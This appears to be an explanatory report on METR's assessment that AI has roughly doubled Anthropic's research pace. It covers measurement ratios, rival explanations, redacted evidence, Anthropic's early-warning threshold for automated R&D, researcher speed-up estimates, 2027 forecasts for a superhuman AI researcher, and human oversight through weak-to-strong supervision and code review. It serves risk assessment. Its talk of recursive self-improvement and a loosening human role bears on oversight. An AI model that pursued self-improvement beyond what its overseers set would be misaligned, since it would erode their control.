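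The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one rate of progress to the period before October 2025 and another to the period since, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the later rate, models gain nearly as much in one year as they previously did in two.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for some of the apparent acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with their models misleading. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though it would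 not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to check the result. Progress may be slower on other tasks, because reinforcement learning and AI research agents both work best when a program can score the result. Agents have done much worse at open-ended research and at inventing a training method in InnovationEval.

Progress is also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had already found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. The most recent part of a trend therefore depends on fewer, harder tasks.

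### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2).

The public part of the case for 80% rests largely on ruling out other explanations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now. Other causes remain possible, such as a better training method that people devised. METR had further reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted them.

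Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on the missing material. METR also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgement that outsiders cannot check.

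The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to the assessment with a rival explanation in a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Most of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace stayed the same until late 2025 and then roughly doubled, so each company has sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later acceleration may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

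This fits the public scores well, including the faster trend Epoch AI found for reasoning models. It would also explain why METR's ratio falls when other developers' models are included, because some of those developers had sped up before the comparison period ended.

The two explanations can both be partly right. Reasoning training may have started Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance may have kept it going as the easy gains ran out. METR similarly thinks the causes have changed over time. The evidence that AI helps Anthropic's research is strong under either explanation, but AI could account for well under 80% of the acceleration.

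### A faster pace or a growing speed-up

A ratio of 1.9 between two steady rates does not show that the speed-up is growing. It would be growing only if progress had accelerated further since October 2025.

There are some signs that progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate could explain the results from public models alone. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. In April it said AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace, and in September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

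These figures come from different methods and do not all measure the same thing, so they do not form a consistent series. A later estimate can also be higher because it includes more months of the faster period. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Even if AI's contribution is growing, progress can keep accelerating only if that growth outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

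### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that they automate research. METR has reviewed two of them. In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report did not give enough evidence for this. Anthropic had relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests.

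The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which readers could easily have taken to mean a factor much lower than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

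Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for faster AI progress. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed this threshold.

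In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so a forecast could be enough for the company to meet the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

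Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the company's researchers far more than twice as fast.

Her argument treats capability as the product of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose better algorithms used to supply 60% of the growth and extra computation 40%. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total growth rate would require algorithms to supply 160% of the old total, so they would have to improve 1.6/0.6, or about 2.7, times as fast.

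Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work about 7 (2.7²) times as fast to make algorithmic progress 2.7 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of about 4 to 9. She raises the estimate to roughly 10 because months of faster progress would use up the easiest improvements.

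The result depends on how much of the earlier growth came from algorithms. If algorithms had contributed 80% of it, the same calculation would require them to improve 2.25 times as fast and researchers to work about 5 times as fast, before the adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

Greenblatt's formula links a doubling of the overall pace to researchers working about 3.5 times as fast. The same measurement can therefore imply a researcher speed-up of anywhere from 3.5 to 10 times, depending on the model of research. Cotra notes that her figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff now report informally, but this is weak support because developers badly misjudged their own speed in 2025.

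### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its views sharply after METR's assessment. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved the group's forecasts only slightly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

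They reached a date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates each research task | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
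| Use a simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration |
| Use the group's full model, assuming a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI now | February 2027 (median) |

The dates look consistent, but several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on staff reports, so an error in either would shift the dates in more than one row. In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. To get the February date, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, most of which the model had given a very low probability. They say they do not yet know why the model was wrong. When they also assumed that AI's speed-up was only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later.

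In May, before METR's assessment, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is more cautious. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November, AISI describes how far and how fast automation will go as uncertain, and gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. Anthropic says that larger training runs may bring diminishing returns, that more data and computation may not produce good research judgement, and that chips or electricity may run short. It considers a stall unlikely because none of its measurements has levelled off so far.

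### What people still do

None of these measurements shows that people are no longer needed. AISI writes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic says it has not reached full automation. Both use "recursive self-improvement" to mean a process that no longer involves people. This is a stricter condition than the one a swap test checks, because a system could get better at improving itself while people still chose its goals.

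Anthropic's data show a wide gap between carrying out research and directing it. In one regular test, Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small model, without changing what the code does. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test supplies both the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic warns that the result does not represent the speed-up in real training.

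In a more open-ended project, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

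Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. This judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common in a researcher's day, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion about 42% of the time.

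People also still do much of the checking, which has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it is merged. The company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website and missed the rest.
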